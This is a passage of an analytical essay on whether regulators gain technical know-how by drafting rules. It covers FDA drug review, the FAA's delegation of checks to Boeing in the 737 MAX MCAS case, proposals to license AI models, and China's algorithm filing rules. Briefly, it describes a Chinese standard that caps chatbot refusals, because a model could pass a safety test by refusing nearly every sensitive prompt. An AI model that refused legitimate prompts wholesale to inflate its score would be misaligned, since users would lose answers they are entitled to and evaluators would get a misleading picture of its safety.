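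FDA loses little money by refusing a drug, because it pools the fees and aims to raise 80 per cent of the total from yearly charges on drugs already on the market and only 20 per cent from new applications. Industry has more influence over the terms of the scheme than over individual approvals, because it negotiates targets with FDA, including review deadlines, before Congress renews the scheme every five years. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group, credits the fees with largely ending the delays Americans used to face in the approval of new medicines. It also points out that FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees if Congress does not renew the law by the end of September 2027, which gives FDA and industry a strong interest in agreeing.

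Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the finding holds, the agency's staff knew how to judge the drugs but sometimes ran out of time. However, the fees pay for most of the reviewers, and the agency would have far fewer without them.

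Reviewers also leave for industry, and the FDA loses their knowledge. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) followed 55 doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the agency. Of the 26 who left, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. Reviewers who hope for such jobs might go easy on future employers, or they might try to impress them by being rigorous.

The losses of 2025 were much larger. FDA's *Net Hiring Data* shows that the drug centre began the 2025 financial year with 6,044 employees and ended it with 4,951, a fall of 18 per cent. It hired 126 people and lost 1,219. By the end of December 2025 it had 4,888 employees. Over the same financial year, the agency's count of staff-years spent on drug reviews rose from 5,001 to 5,153, because most of the departures came in the last quarter and the count treats paid leave as work. The count was therefore a misleading measure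 of FDA's expertise that year.

The FDA has not recovered in 2026. Bilodeau reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026) that it had more than 1,000 vacancies in November. The drug centre has had at least five directors since January 2025, by BioPharma Dive's count, and the agency has struggled to replace experienced reviewers. On 1 December, Gardner reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026) that some analysts no longer expect a permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends.

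Reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 novel drugs that FDA approved in 2025, according to an Endpoints News analysis cited in *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, a newsletter article from the consultancy The FDA Group. The analysis covered only approved drugs, so it could not show whether other applications had stalled. Reviewers can also meet a deadline and still miss the 50 patients who dropped out. If reviews have become weaker, it may take years for patients to develop the side effects that a more experienced reviewer would have suspected.

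The FDA's rules, templates and archive of past reviews survive all this. They give new staff a much better start than Kelsey's colleagues had, but they don't replace someone who has read fifty applications. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about how organisations learn, the damage could last.

### Pre-Cert: a trial scheme that ran out of law

With software, FDA had a chance to learn about an unfamiliar technology before writing rules for it. The 1976 law on medical devices suits a pacemaker better than an app that its maker changes every few weeks. In 2017 FDA launched the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, to test whether it could judge the developer instead of each product. A company that proved it built and monitored software well would face lighter reviews. FDA picked nine participants, including Apple, Samsung, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson and Roche, as Citeline's *'Excellence'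 In Health-Software Design* reported at the time.

FDA stopped at nine participants because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more people. The other legal limits did more damage. FDA could not make participants hand over anything that existing law did not already require. It tested the scheme only on new kinds of device, and there were few of those. And if it wrote special conditions for a participant's device, those conditions would have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot.

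FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the report that closed the five-year pilot, concluded that the approach was not practical under the agency's current powers and that a new system would need a new law. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, mentions an expert who had warned FDA of this early on.

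The pilot did teach FDA staff something about software. They visited the companies, talked to their engineers, and saw how they tested code automatically and tracked malfunctions in products already in use. They collected 250 measures that companies use to monitor their own work. They also learned that judging the company could not replace checks of an individual device's clinical performance and security for all moderate-risk devices, and that those checks were particularly valuable for riskier and newer ones.

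The FDA tried replacing some of the usual technical documents with a short summary of its visit to the company. Reviewers who had not taken part in such visits found that these summaries raised more questions than they answered. A bare statement that the company had passed worked better, and so did a full, detailed report. The staff who went had learned things that their colleagues could not get from a page or two, even one written by someone at the same agency.

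All of this knowledge came from nine firms that had volunteered and stood to gain from lighter reviews. The FDA decided what to ask but could not require the firms to answer.

### An FDA for AI

Several people have proposed that companies should need a government licence before releasing the most advanced AI models, as they do for drugs. *Certified Safe* sets out such a scheme in detail, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, where manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. A developer would need permission before training any model that used more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would verify the results before allowing release.

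This would combine drafting with reviewing, since officials would write new requirements for each model and then immediately see whether anyone could meet them. The small number of such models to regulate, which *Certified Safe* counts as an advantage, is a drawback for learning. FDA's reviewers became good at their work by seeing thousands of applications, while an AI regulator might see a few dozen a year, each different from the last.

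Carpenter doubts that the drug model would transfer easily to AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a licence depend on them. They see four problems with applying it to frontier AI. First, customers can retrain a model, connect it to other software and use it for things its developer never considered, whereas a tablet has the same ingredients in every pharmacy. Second, nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood of some of the harms people fear from AI, while regulators know roughly what harm a drug can do to a body and can estimate how often. Third, those harms may spread to people who never used the model. Fourth, responsibility is divided among developers, the companies that build on their models, and users.

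They recommend experimenting, learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and improving the tests, after which approval might become workable. That sequence fits the FDA's own history better than the phrase "an FDA for AI" does, because the agency reviewed safety applications for 24 years before Congress asked it to judge whether drugs worked.

FDA's approach to AI in medical devices partly addresses the problem of products that change after approval. A manufacturer can get approval in advance for a defined range of changes, so it doesn't need a new review every time it updates the software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this the standout feature of FDA's system. It adds, however, that FDA watches devices less closely after approval than before it, and that most of these devices do one narrow job whose performance reviewers can still assess. A general-purpose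 model has no single job to assess.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a later defence of licensing, addresses different worries. It argues that developers should have to make a case for a model's safety before they start building it, that the procedure would protect them against unfair decisions, and that Congress could leave the details to agencies able to revise them quickly. Flexible rules would help with a fast-moving technology, but officials would still need to know which experiment shows that a model is safe, so Carpenter and Ezell's doubts on that point still stand.

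Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that in May, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said officials were considering a process that would prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The order that President Trump signed in June ruled out any mandatory licence. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that it also did not compel companies to share information about their latest models. An official working under that order is in a weaker position than Kelsey was in 1960, because a company that dislikes the questions can stop answering them and release its model anyway.

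Congress has since taken up a stronger version. In September, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to stop a release, and OpenAI asked for mandatory evaluations before deployment. Anthropic proposed in a confidential draft that the government should block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would find such a threshold harder to apply than drug law, because they would have to forecast a disaster that no test could safely produce, rather than count what happened to several thousand patients who took a drug.

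## The FAA: aircraft rules and checking delegated to manufacturers

FDA statisticians recalculate a drug company's results from its patient records. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, has far too few engineers to do the same for an airliner, so it delegates most of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, whom it authorises to act on its behalf. But the FAA also writes rules for individual new designs while their designers are available to answer questions, which gives its officials an unusually good chance to learn as they draft.

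### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The standards include how the aircraft must handle near a stall (the point where the wings lose lift) and how often its systems may fail. The worse the result of a failure, the rarer it must be. For a failure that could destroy the aircraft, engineers put the limit at about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be enough to cause it.

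The company and the FAA first agree on which standards apply and how the company will show that it meets each one. The company then submits certification plans, carries out the analyses and tests, and reports the results. Late in the process, FAA pilots fly the aircraft. A large project takes about five years.

Most airliners are revisions of older ones. For a revision, the company has to show only that the parts it changed, and the parts those changes affect, meet current standards. The Boeing 737 received its first certificate in 1967. The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, was the twelfth model derived from it.

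### Engineers who answer to two employers

In 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people, and the government asked the National Research Council whether the FAA's system worked. The Council's study, *Improving Aircraft Safety* (1980), reported that Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers working on its new 767 at the peak. The FAA team for a new airliner had 20 to 30 people, most of whom had other duties too. Lockheed estimated that certifying one wide-body aircraft meant submitting 300,000 drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports.

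The FAA closed the gap with company engineers called designees, who typically had 15 to 20 years' experience and knew the design from daily work on it. The committee acknowledged that designees answered to both their employer and the FAA, but thought that professional pride and the company's interest in a safe aircraft kept them honest. It called the system indispensable, partly because the FAA kept the most critical decisions for its own staff, including all analyses of what would happen if something failed.

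The committee was much more worried about the FAA's staff. After interviewing engineers on both sides, it concluded that those in industry were more competent and more up to date. The FAA had once employed recognised authorities, two of whom wrote one of the earliest books on flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart. Many of its engineers had learned by working on one new design after another while the industry was young. By 1980 they were retiring, and their successors could expect to work on fewer new designs. The committee named several subjects in which the FAA lagged, including active control systems, which use a computer to move the aircraft's control surfaces.

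Company engineers briefed FAA staff systematically, so officials were learning from industry. The committee thought the briefings mainly helped the companies, which could use them as a checklist to make sure they had forgotten nothing. FAA staff asked sensible questions about whether a design met the rules but seldom asked whether the rules were the right ones. Some told the committee they feared their superiors would not support them if they went beyond the letter of a regulation.

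The FAA had been appointing designees one at a time, after checking each person's qualifications. In 2005 it delegated more by creating the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company to choose the employees who act for the agency. Boeing's ODA began in 2009 and had about 1,500 people ten years later, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an inquiry by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff for all of Boeing's airliners. Only 24 were engineers, and some of those were new to the work. Boeing designees were supposed to try to settle difficult questions inside the company before taking them to the FAA.

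### Writing a rule for one design

When a manufacturer wants to use something that the standards didn't anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements that apply to that design and have the force of a rule. The work often starts with an issue paper, in which FAA engineers set out a problem and their position on it. The company replies, and the two sides exchange responses until they agree. The FAA must close every issue paper before it grants the certificate.

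Writing special conditions should teach officials more than any other kind of drafting. They have to find out how the new feature works and how it might fail, and within a few years they see whether their wording suits a real aircraft. But they learn mainly from one company. In 1980 the FAA usually settled special conditions without the public comment period that other rules received, and the committee urged it to let outsiders respond. The FAA now invites comments on most of them.

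The Boeing 787 shows that officials can learn enough from drafting a rule to identify the right danger, yet still accept weak evidence that the manufacturer has dealt with it. Boeing chose large lithium-ion batteries for the aircraft, but the existing standards had been written for older kinds of battery. In 2007 the FAA issued nine special conditions, one of which required a design that prevented a self-sustaining rise in temperature or pressure. To write that condition, its staff had to know that one overheating cell can set off its neighbours. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries overheated within nine days and the FAA grounded the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded that Boeing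 had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had failed to notice.

Drafting can also show officials that nobody has the answer. In the 1970s more passengers were surviving crashes only to face a fire in the cabin, so the FAA started work on three rules about flammability, smoke and toxic fumes. Research then showed that laboratory tests were little like a fire in a real aircraft, and in 1977 the agency withdrew all three proposals. The 1980 committee criticised it for starting without adequate data. But the FAA went on to burn full-size cabins at its technical centre in New Jersey, and in the mid-1980s it issued rules on seat cushions and wall panels based on those tests. Drafting the first rules had given the agency a reason to investigate, but its understanding came from the tests.

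### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different place, and this tended to pitch the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like the older model. When the nose rose too far, MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on a sensor near the nose that measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

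In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and in manoeuvres that airline passengers hardly ever experience. It could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

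Boeing had already put a system with the same name on an Air Force tanker, so its engineers did not regard MCAS as new. But the tanker's MCAS used two sensors and acted only once each time it was triggered, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX it could act repeatedly, and pilots had to follow a separate procedure to turn it off, but Boeing had removed mention of MCAS from their manual.

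On 29 October 2018, MCAS acted on a false sensor reading and pushed the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on a false reading, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after the other major aviation authorities had done so.

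### What the FAA knew

The FAA had known that MCAS existed. Boeing told Congress that it had informed the agency many times that MCAS had been extended to work at low speed, and that FAA staff had seen this in test flights. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) accepts that Boeing had mentioned the system but describes an effort to make it sound minor. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and a Boeing designee agreed.

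About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed, not knowing about the change. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republican members called it partisan, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* noted. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review had reached a similar view of what the FAA knew. Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS, and it had scattered its description of the system across several documents that went to different groups at the agency. In 2021 the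 Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, found that limits in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The office also found, AVweb reported, that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which did not deal adequately with new technology in old models.

Delegation made the misunderstanding harder to correct. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. FAA staff had at first kept responsibility for the two safety assessments that covered MCAS, as the 1980 committee would have expected. In December 2016 they accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. The next month they rejected a draft of the other because it needed corrections, and at the same time delegated its final approval to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.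 Boeing had not updated its safety assessment since the time when MCAS worked only at high speed.

Some of the people authorised to act for the FAA knew of the flaw in MCAS, but the agency itself did not. In December 2015 a Boeing designee emailed colleagues to ask, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation"? (AOA is the angle of attack, which the sensor measures.) That concern never reached the FAA, and neither did the result of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS acted wrongly and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing recorded the result in internal documents six times, but no rule required it to tell the agency.

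An agency may employ people who understand a technology and still overrule them, as the FAA sometimes did. The House Transportation Committee documented cases in which FAA specialists judged a Boeing design unsafe and their managers sided with the company. One case concerned how well the MAX's rudder cables would survive fragments from a broken engine.

### The paper nobody wrote

The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that there should have been one. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, which means balancing it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. MCAS used it to change how heavy the control column felt, a use that the regulations did not address. The reviewers believed that an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could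 overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

The reviewers were writing with hindsight, and the 787 battery suggests that the FAA could have written a good paper and still missed the flaw. Even so, their finding strongly supports the idea that officials learn by drafting, because the reviewers had studied Boeing's documents for two weeks and could say what writing the paper would probably have revealed. They also thought the FAA would have required the paper if its technical staff had been fully aware of how MCAS worked. Officials have to understand a feature well enough to see that it is new before they can learn more by writing a rule about it.

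The FAA's existing rules also contained a serious mistake. FAA guidance for test flights often assumed that a pilot needs one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing treated those four seconds as the time airline pilots would actually take. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a crew could easily correct. In ten seconds, it would reach the full 2.5 degrees.

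Relying on that assumption, Boeing expected the crew to deal with a false activation, so its analysis did not rate one as dangerous enough to need a second sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study that supported the four-second figure. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer response times even for events they expected, and FAA research on private pilots had found delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. The FAA already had this research. The figure had stayed in official guidance after anyone knew where it came from, and because it was official, Boeing had little reason to question it. Written rules, which helped FDA reviewers pass on a good definition of a trial, can pass on a guess just as easily.

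### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

John Downer, a sociologist of technological risk, explained the FAA's reliance on manufacturers ten years before the MAX inquiries. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, he argued that regulators of complex technologies face a barrier that hiring cannot remove (Downer, 2009). Judging whether a test resembles real flight, or whether an analysis has covered everything that could go wrong, takes tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The manufacturer's engineers have it and government officials mostly don't, so the FAA delegates technical questions to those engineers and concentrates on whether it can trust them. *Trust and technology*, the later journal version, describes this as regulating "at a distance".

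If Downer is right, even an honest, well-funded regulator would depend on industry, so dependence alone is not a sign of regulatory capture. Drafting rules would make officials better judges of people and procedures, and perhaps of whether an engineer is evading a question, but it would not teach them to assess the engineering itself.

The MAX supports part of this. The FAA had trusted Boeing's designees, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs that Boeing was putting undue pressure on them. A regulator that was good at judging people would have made that pressure its main concern. But the barrier doesn't explain why the FAA missed the flaw. A regulator can ask how many sensors a system uses, and what happens if one fails, without having spent years in a design office. Similarly, FDA reviewers can check a drug trial without being able to invent the drug. The Joint Authorities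 reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

Defenders of delegation can point to the safety record. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95 per cent in two decades. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, writing after both MAX crashes, reported a worldwide average over five years of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. It also noted that only one passenger had died on an American airline in more than ten years. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but the collision had nothing to do with how the FAA certifies aircraft.

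Flying can be very safe under delegation, but we can't tell from the figures whether delegation caused the improvement. The FAA had been using designees for decades when deaths began to fall sharply. In 1998 the National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process*, a chapter of a study of the agency's certification service, found that the accident rate per departure had improved only slightly in 20 years. Deaths then fell under much the same system. By then, airlines and the FAA had begun to pool data on near misses, and pilots had better warning equipment and training.

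Downer (2016), in *The Aviation Paradox*, offers another explanation of why airliners are so reliable: manufacturers change designs cautiously, the aircraft fly in large numbers, and manufacturers learn from each accident. Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because a hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to accumulate the hours. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to build up a similar record, so experts know much less about how reliable they are. AI developers make thousands of copies of a model but replace it within months, often with one that can do things its predecessor couldn't, so an old model's record is a poor guide to the next one's reliability.

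The MAX doesn't fit this explanation well either. On paper, Boeing had cautiously changed a proven design, which is why so little of it was scrutinized again. The process did not require anyone to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors because they were the same as on the previous 737, even though MCAS used them in a new and much more dangerous way.

### After the crashes

Unusually, the FAA examined this system in detail itself. It grounded the MAX for 20 months and convened a board of independent experts to evaluate Boeing's redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once per event. The agency learned this through investigation and testing, while it had the power to keep a finished aircraft from flying.

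Even then, the FAA did not always work independently. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, a question the original approval had gotten wrong.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave. It must also approve each employee a company chooses for its ODA, as it did before 2005. The law also authorised money to recruit engineers, software experts and specialists in human behaviour. The duty to validate assumptions matters most here, because the FAA can do this properly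 only if its own staff know something about pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had found very few specialists in human behaviour among those who certified aircraft.

In February 2021 the inspector general reported that the FAA had still not set up thorough oversight of Boeing's designees and was struggling with limited engineering resources (*Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog*, Insurance Journal, 2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations (Shepardson, Reuters, 2021).

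The Act also set up a group of outside experts to review how manufacturers used their delegated powers. The group reported in February 2024, seven weeks after a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. It found that Boeing's senior managers and other employees had different beliefs about safety at the company. Boeing had reorganised its ODA to protect the designees, but managers could still retaliate against them, for instance through decisions about pay and layoffs.

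In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September it proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations in 2023 and 2024. In one, a Boeing employee pressed a designee to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although the designee had found that it did not meet the standards. The designee was right about the aircraft, as was the one who asked about the sensor about eight years earlier, but this time the FAA found out.

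Two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA gave Boeing back some of its power to certify aircraft. The agency had issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself since 2019, and for every new 787 since 2022. Boeing's designees and FAA inspectors would now issue them in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching how Boeing builds the aircraft, where they are more likely to see mistakes themselves.

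## China's algorithm rules: a filing system reused in each new rule

The FAA writes special conditions for one aircraft design at a time. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, has taken a similar approach to AI, writing a separate rule for each new kind of product that worried it. Each rule has required companies to file information about their algorithms. Matt Sheehan had these rules in mind when he wrote that officials build know-how by issuing them, so they are the best place to test his claim.

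### Three rules in two years

The CAC's main job is controlling what people in China read and watch online, and its first AI rule grew out of that job. By 2016 the country's most popular news app was Toutiao, owned by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Its algorithm picked stories to suit each reader's interests, and ByteDance's founder told a magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for a story's prominence, but with Toutiao it couldn't. In 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

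*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the dispute up to the rule on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Platforms must manually adjust their lists of trending topics to reflect official values, and users may turn recommendations off. Companies may not use customer data to charge people unreasonably different prices, and they must protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms. The rule also created the algorithm registry.

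The CAC and two ministries signed the synthetic media rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect in January 2023. It covers text, images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. Providers must put a digital watermark in all of this content and add a visible label where it might mislead people. The rule also extended the duty to file to firms that supply the technology to other companies.

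That rule technically covered chatbots, but its drafters had faked videos in mind, and labels do little about wrong or politically forbidden answers. The CAC published a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. The new rule added duties covering training data. Inspectors can also make a company explain where the data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works, a power comparable to the information requests EU officials can send to model providers.

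### What companies file

A provider must file within ten working days of launch if its algorithm has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is broad enough that the first filings the CAC published, in August 2022, included search filters and apps that recommend parenting tips. Each algorithm needs its own filing, so some companies have made more than five for a single app.

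The public sees only the algorithm's name, type and use, with a short non-technical description. In its manual for companies, the CAC also asks them to list the datasets they trained the algorithm on, state whether the input data include biometric or identity information, and upload a security self-assessment. The manual does not explain what a self-assessment should contain. Sheehan thinks companies probably follow a 2018 CAC document on online services that can sway public opinion.

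Filing with the Chinese government normally creates a record without giving permission. In 2023 the CAC began withholding acceptance of chatbot filings until officials were satisfied that the model was safe, so in practice companies needed approval. At first, officials and companies worked out informally what counted as safe. In October 2023 a national standards body published draft requirements under which less than 4 per cent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts, on subjects such as politics and race, had to be acceptable. The draft also covered how often a model could refuse to answer such prompts.

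Suppose a company tests its chatbot with 1,000 sensitive prompts. The chatbot declines 950 and gives unacceptable answers to 20 of the other 50. If refusals count as acceptable, it scores 98 per cent, although two in five of its real answers were bad. A cap on refusals closes that loophole, and whoever thought of it had to know how chatbots behave. That is modest but real technical understanding, though it belonged to the people who wrote the standard, who may not have been CAC staff.

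### Sheehan's evidence and his inference

Sheehan contrasts China's narrow rules with the EU's AI Act, which tries to cover nearly all uses of AI in one law. When a narrow rule proves incomplete, the CAC issues another. This confuses companies, but officials accept the confusion while the technology is changing fast. In each round, officials deal with companies and learn who the important people are and what they themselves don't know. They can then train or hire staff to fill those gaps. Each round also produces a tool, such as the registry, that the next can reuse. Eventually the government can build a national AI law on the narrow rules, as it did for the internet with the Cybersecurity Law of 2017.

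There is good evidence that the registry is a reusable tool. The drafters of both later rules relied on it, and the CAC adapted it for them. Drafters are still building on it. In April 2026, according to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*, the CAC and four other agencies issued a rule on AI that imitates a human personality and maintains an emotional relationship with its users. By the end of October, the CAC had accepted a filing from the first such service.

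The evidence for know-how is much thinner. Sheehan relies mainly on a meeting between CAC officials and ByteDance staff, reported by the Wall Street Journal. The officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and ByteDance's staff fell back on metaphors and simple language. Sheehan calls such meetings awkward but probably necessary, and infers that officials learn from them. That may well be true, but the account of this meeting shows only that the officials understood little of the technology.

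The timing also weakens his argument. The two sides were discussing algorithms that ByteDance had filed, so the CAC had already finished drafting the recommendation rule. It had also commissioned technical work on these algorithms as early as 2019. If the drafting and the technical work had taught the agency how the algorithms function, the officials at the meeting had not learned it. They may not have been the people who drafted the rule, but in that case the drafters' knowledge had not reached the people reading the filings.

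The history of labelling supports Sheehan better. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and people worried about privacy and faked videos. That November the CAC responded with a rule requiring conspicuous labels on false audio and video, but the rule was vague about what it covered. The synthetic media rule of 2022 distinguished between content that needs only a watermark and content that also needs a visible label. A technical standard added detail in 2023. Rules devoted entirely to labelling took effect in September 2025 and require both visible marks and marks in a file's metadata. Officials found the gaps in one text and closed them in the next, which looks like learning, although outside experts may have done much of this work.

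### "True and accurate"

The April 2023 draft on generative AI required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and required the content their models generated to be "true and accurate". No provider could have complied, because companies train language models on text from millions of websites, far more than anyone can check, and the models sometimes generate false statements.

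Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the draft with the final version of July 2023. The final version only required providers to "take effective measures to improve" the quality of their training data. The drafters also deleted the demand for true and accurate output and instead asked providers to take steps to make it more accurate and reliable. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in its *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, attributes the deletion to criticism from commentators. Sun and Zeng name organizations whose feedback seems to have influenced the final version, including Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other technology companies, along with research institutes attached to government bodies.

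The companies were right on this point, and the CAC dropped a duty that nobody could meet. Drafting worked as its defenders say it should, because officials wrote down a precise demand and people who build models could then explain why it was impossible. But the CAC's staff had little time to check anything themselves, because the agency approved its final text on 23 May, thirteen days after the comment period closed. The FAA, by contrast, ran its own tests after its first cabin-fire rules failed.

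Other changes had nothing to do with how language models work. The drafters removed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, dropped a ban on profiling users from what they type, and added articles on encouraging innovation. They also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content, and this change did have a technical side, since retraining is expensive. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) attributes the softer wording to consultation with industry.

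Zhang (2024), a legal scholar, goes further, arguing that the rule offers the Chinese public little protection and mainly signals to the industry that the government wants it to grow. The pressure may not have come only from companies, since the national planning agency and the science ministry, which both have a stake in growth, joined the CAC in issuing the final version. Not every change favored companies. In Sun and Zeng's reading, inspectors can now demand the training data and algorithms themselves, while the draft asked only for descriptions.

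The CAC probably learned one fact about language models from people who had an interest in sharing it. Nothing in the episode shows that its staff could have noticed if the companies had falsely claimed that something was impossible.

### Where the knowledge sits

The CAC knows a lot about controlling online content but much less about the technical side of AI, so it relies on outside experts. It may consult more than a hundred of them on a single rule, and it asks some to write parts of the text.

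In early 2019 it got an alliance of companies, universities and state bodies to set up a technical committee on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, led the work. The committee held seminars with the big platforms, collected examples of deepfake software and drew up an evaluation for news recommendation systems. This was two years before the CAC published its first draft on recommendation algorithms, so the state began by studying them, even if the wish to regulate prompted the study.

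The academy's specialists work for the state, unlike the contractors who supplied EPA's knowledge of coke ovens, and some of them have stayed with the subject. Shi Lin, the director who led the 2019 committee, also leads an AI safety committee that the alliance founded in 2023. The academy retains knowledge better than the CAC, where two bureaus seem to have done the drafting, one for the recommendation and synthetic media rules and another for generative AI. If so, the officials who wrote "true and accurate" had not worked on the earlier rules, and anything their colleagues had learned had to reach them from another office.

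Companies also shaped what officials knew. In May 2020 the policy institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report arguing that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in state media. The CAC put the term in the title of its synthetic media rule and defined the technology as broadly as Tencent had. The rule therefore covered generated text and image enhancement, though officials had first planned it for face-swapping. Tencent may have helped bring more of its own business under regulation than it intended.

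Sociologists and journalists supplied the rest of the knowledge behind the recommendation rule, including nearly all of it on food delivery. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published an investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, the two companies that dominate food delivery. Their algorithms set such tight delivery times that riders ran red lights, and some died. Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that it protects workers because of the article. The CAC deserves credit for listening to the reporters and academics who had found the problem.

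Meituan later said in its registry filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of how long a delivery should take and uses the longest. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had been a top priority, so the companies were taking the rule seriously. But nobody outside the CAC can tell whether an official ever checked the filing against riders' actual delivery times.

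### Questioning the chatbots

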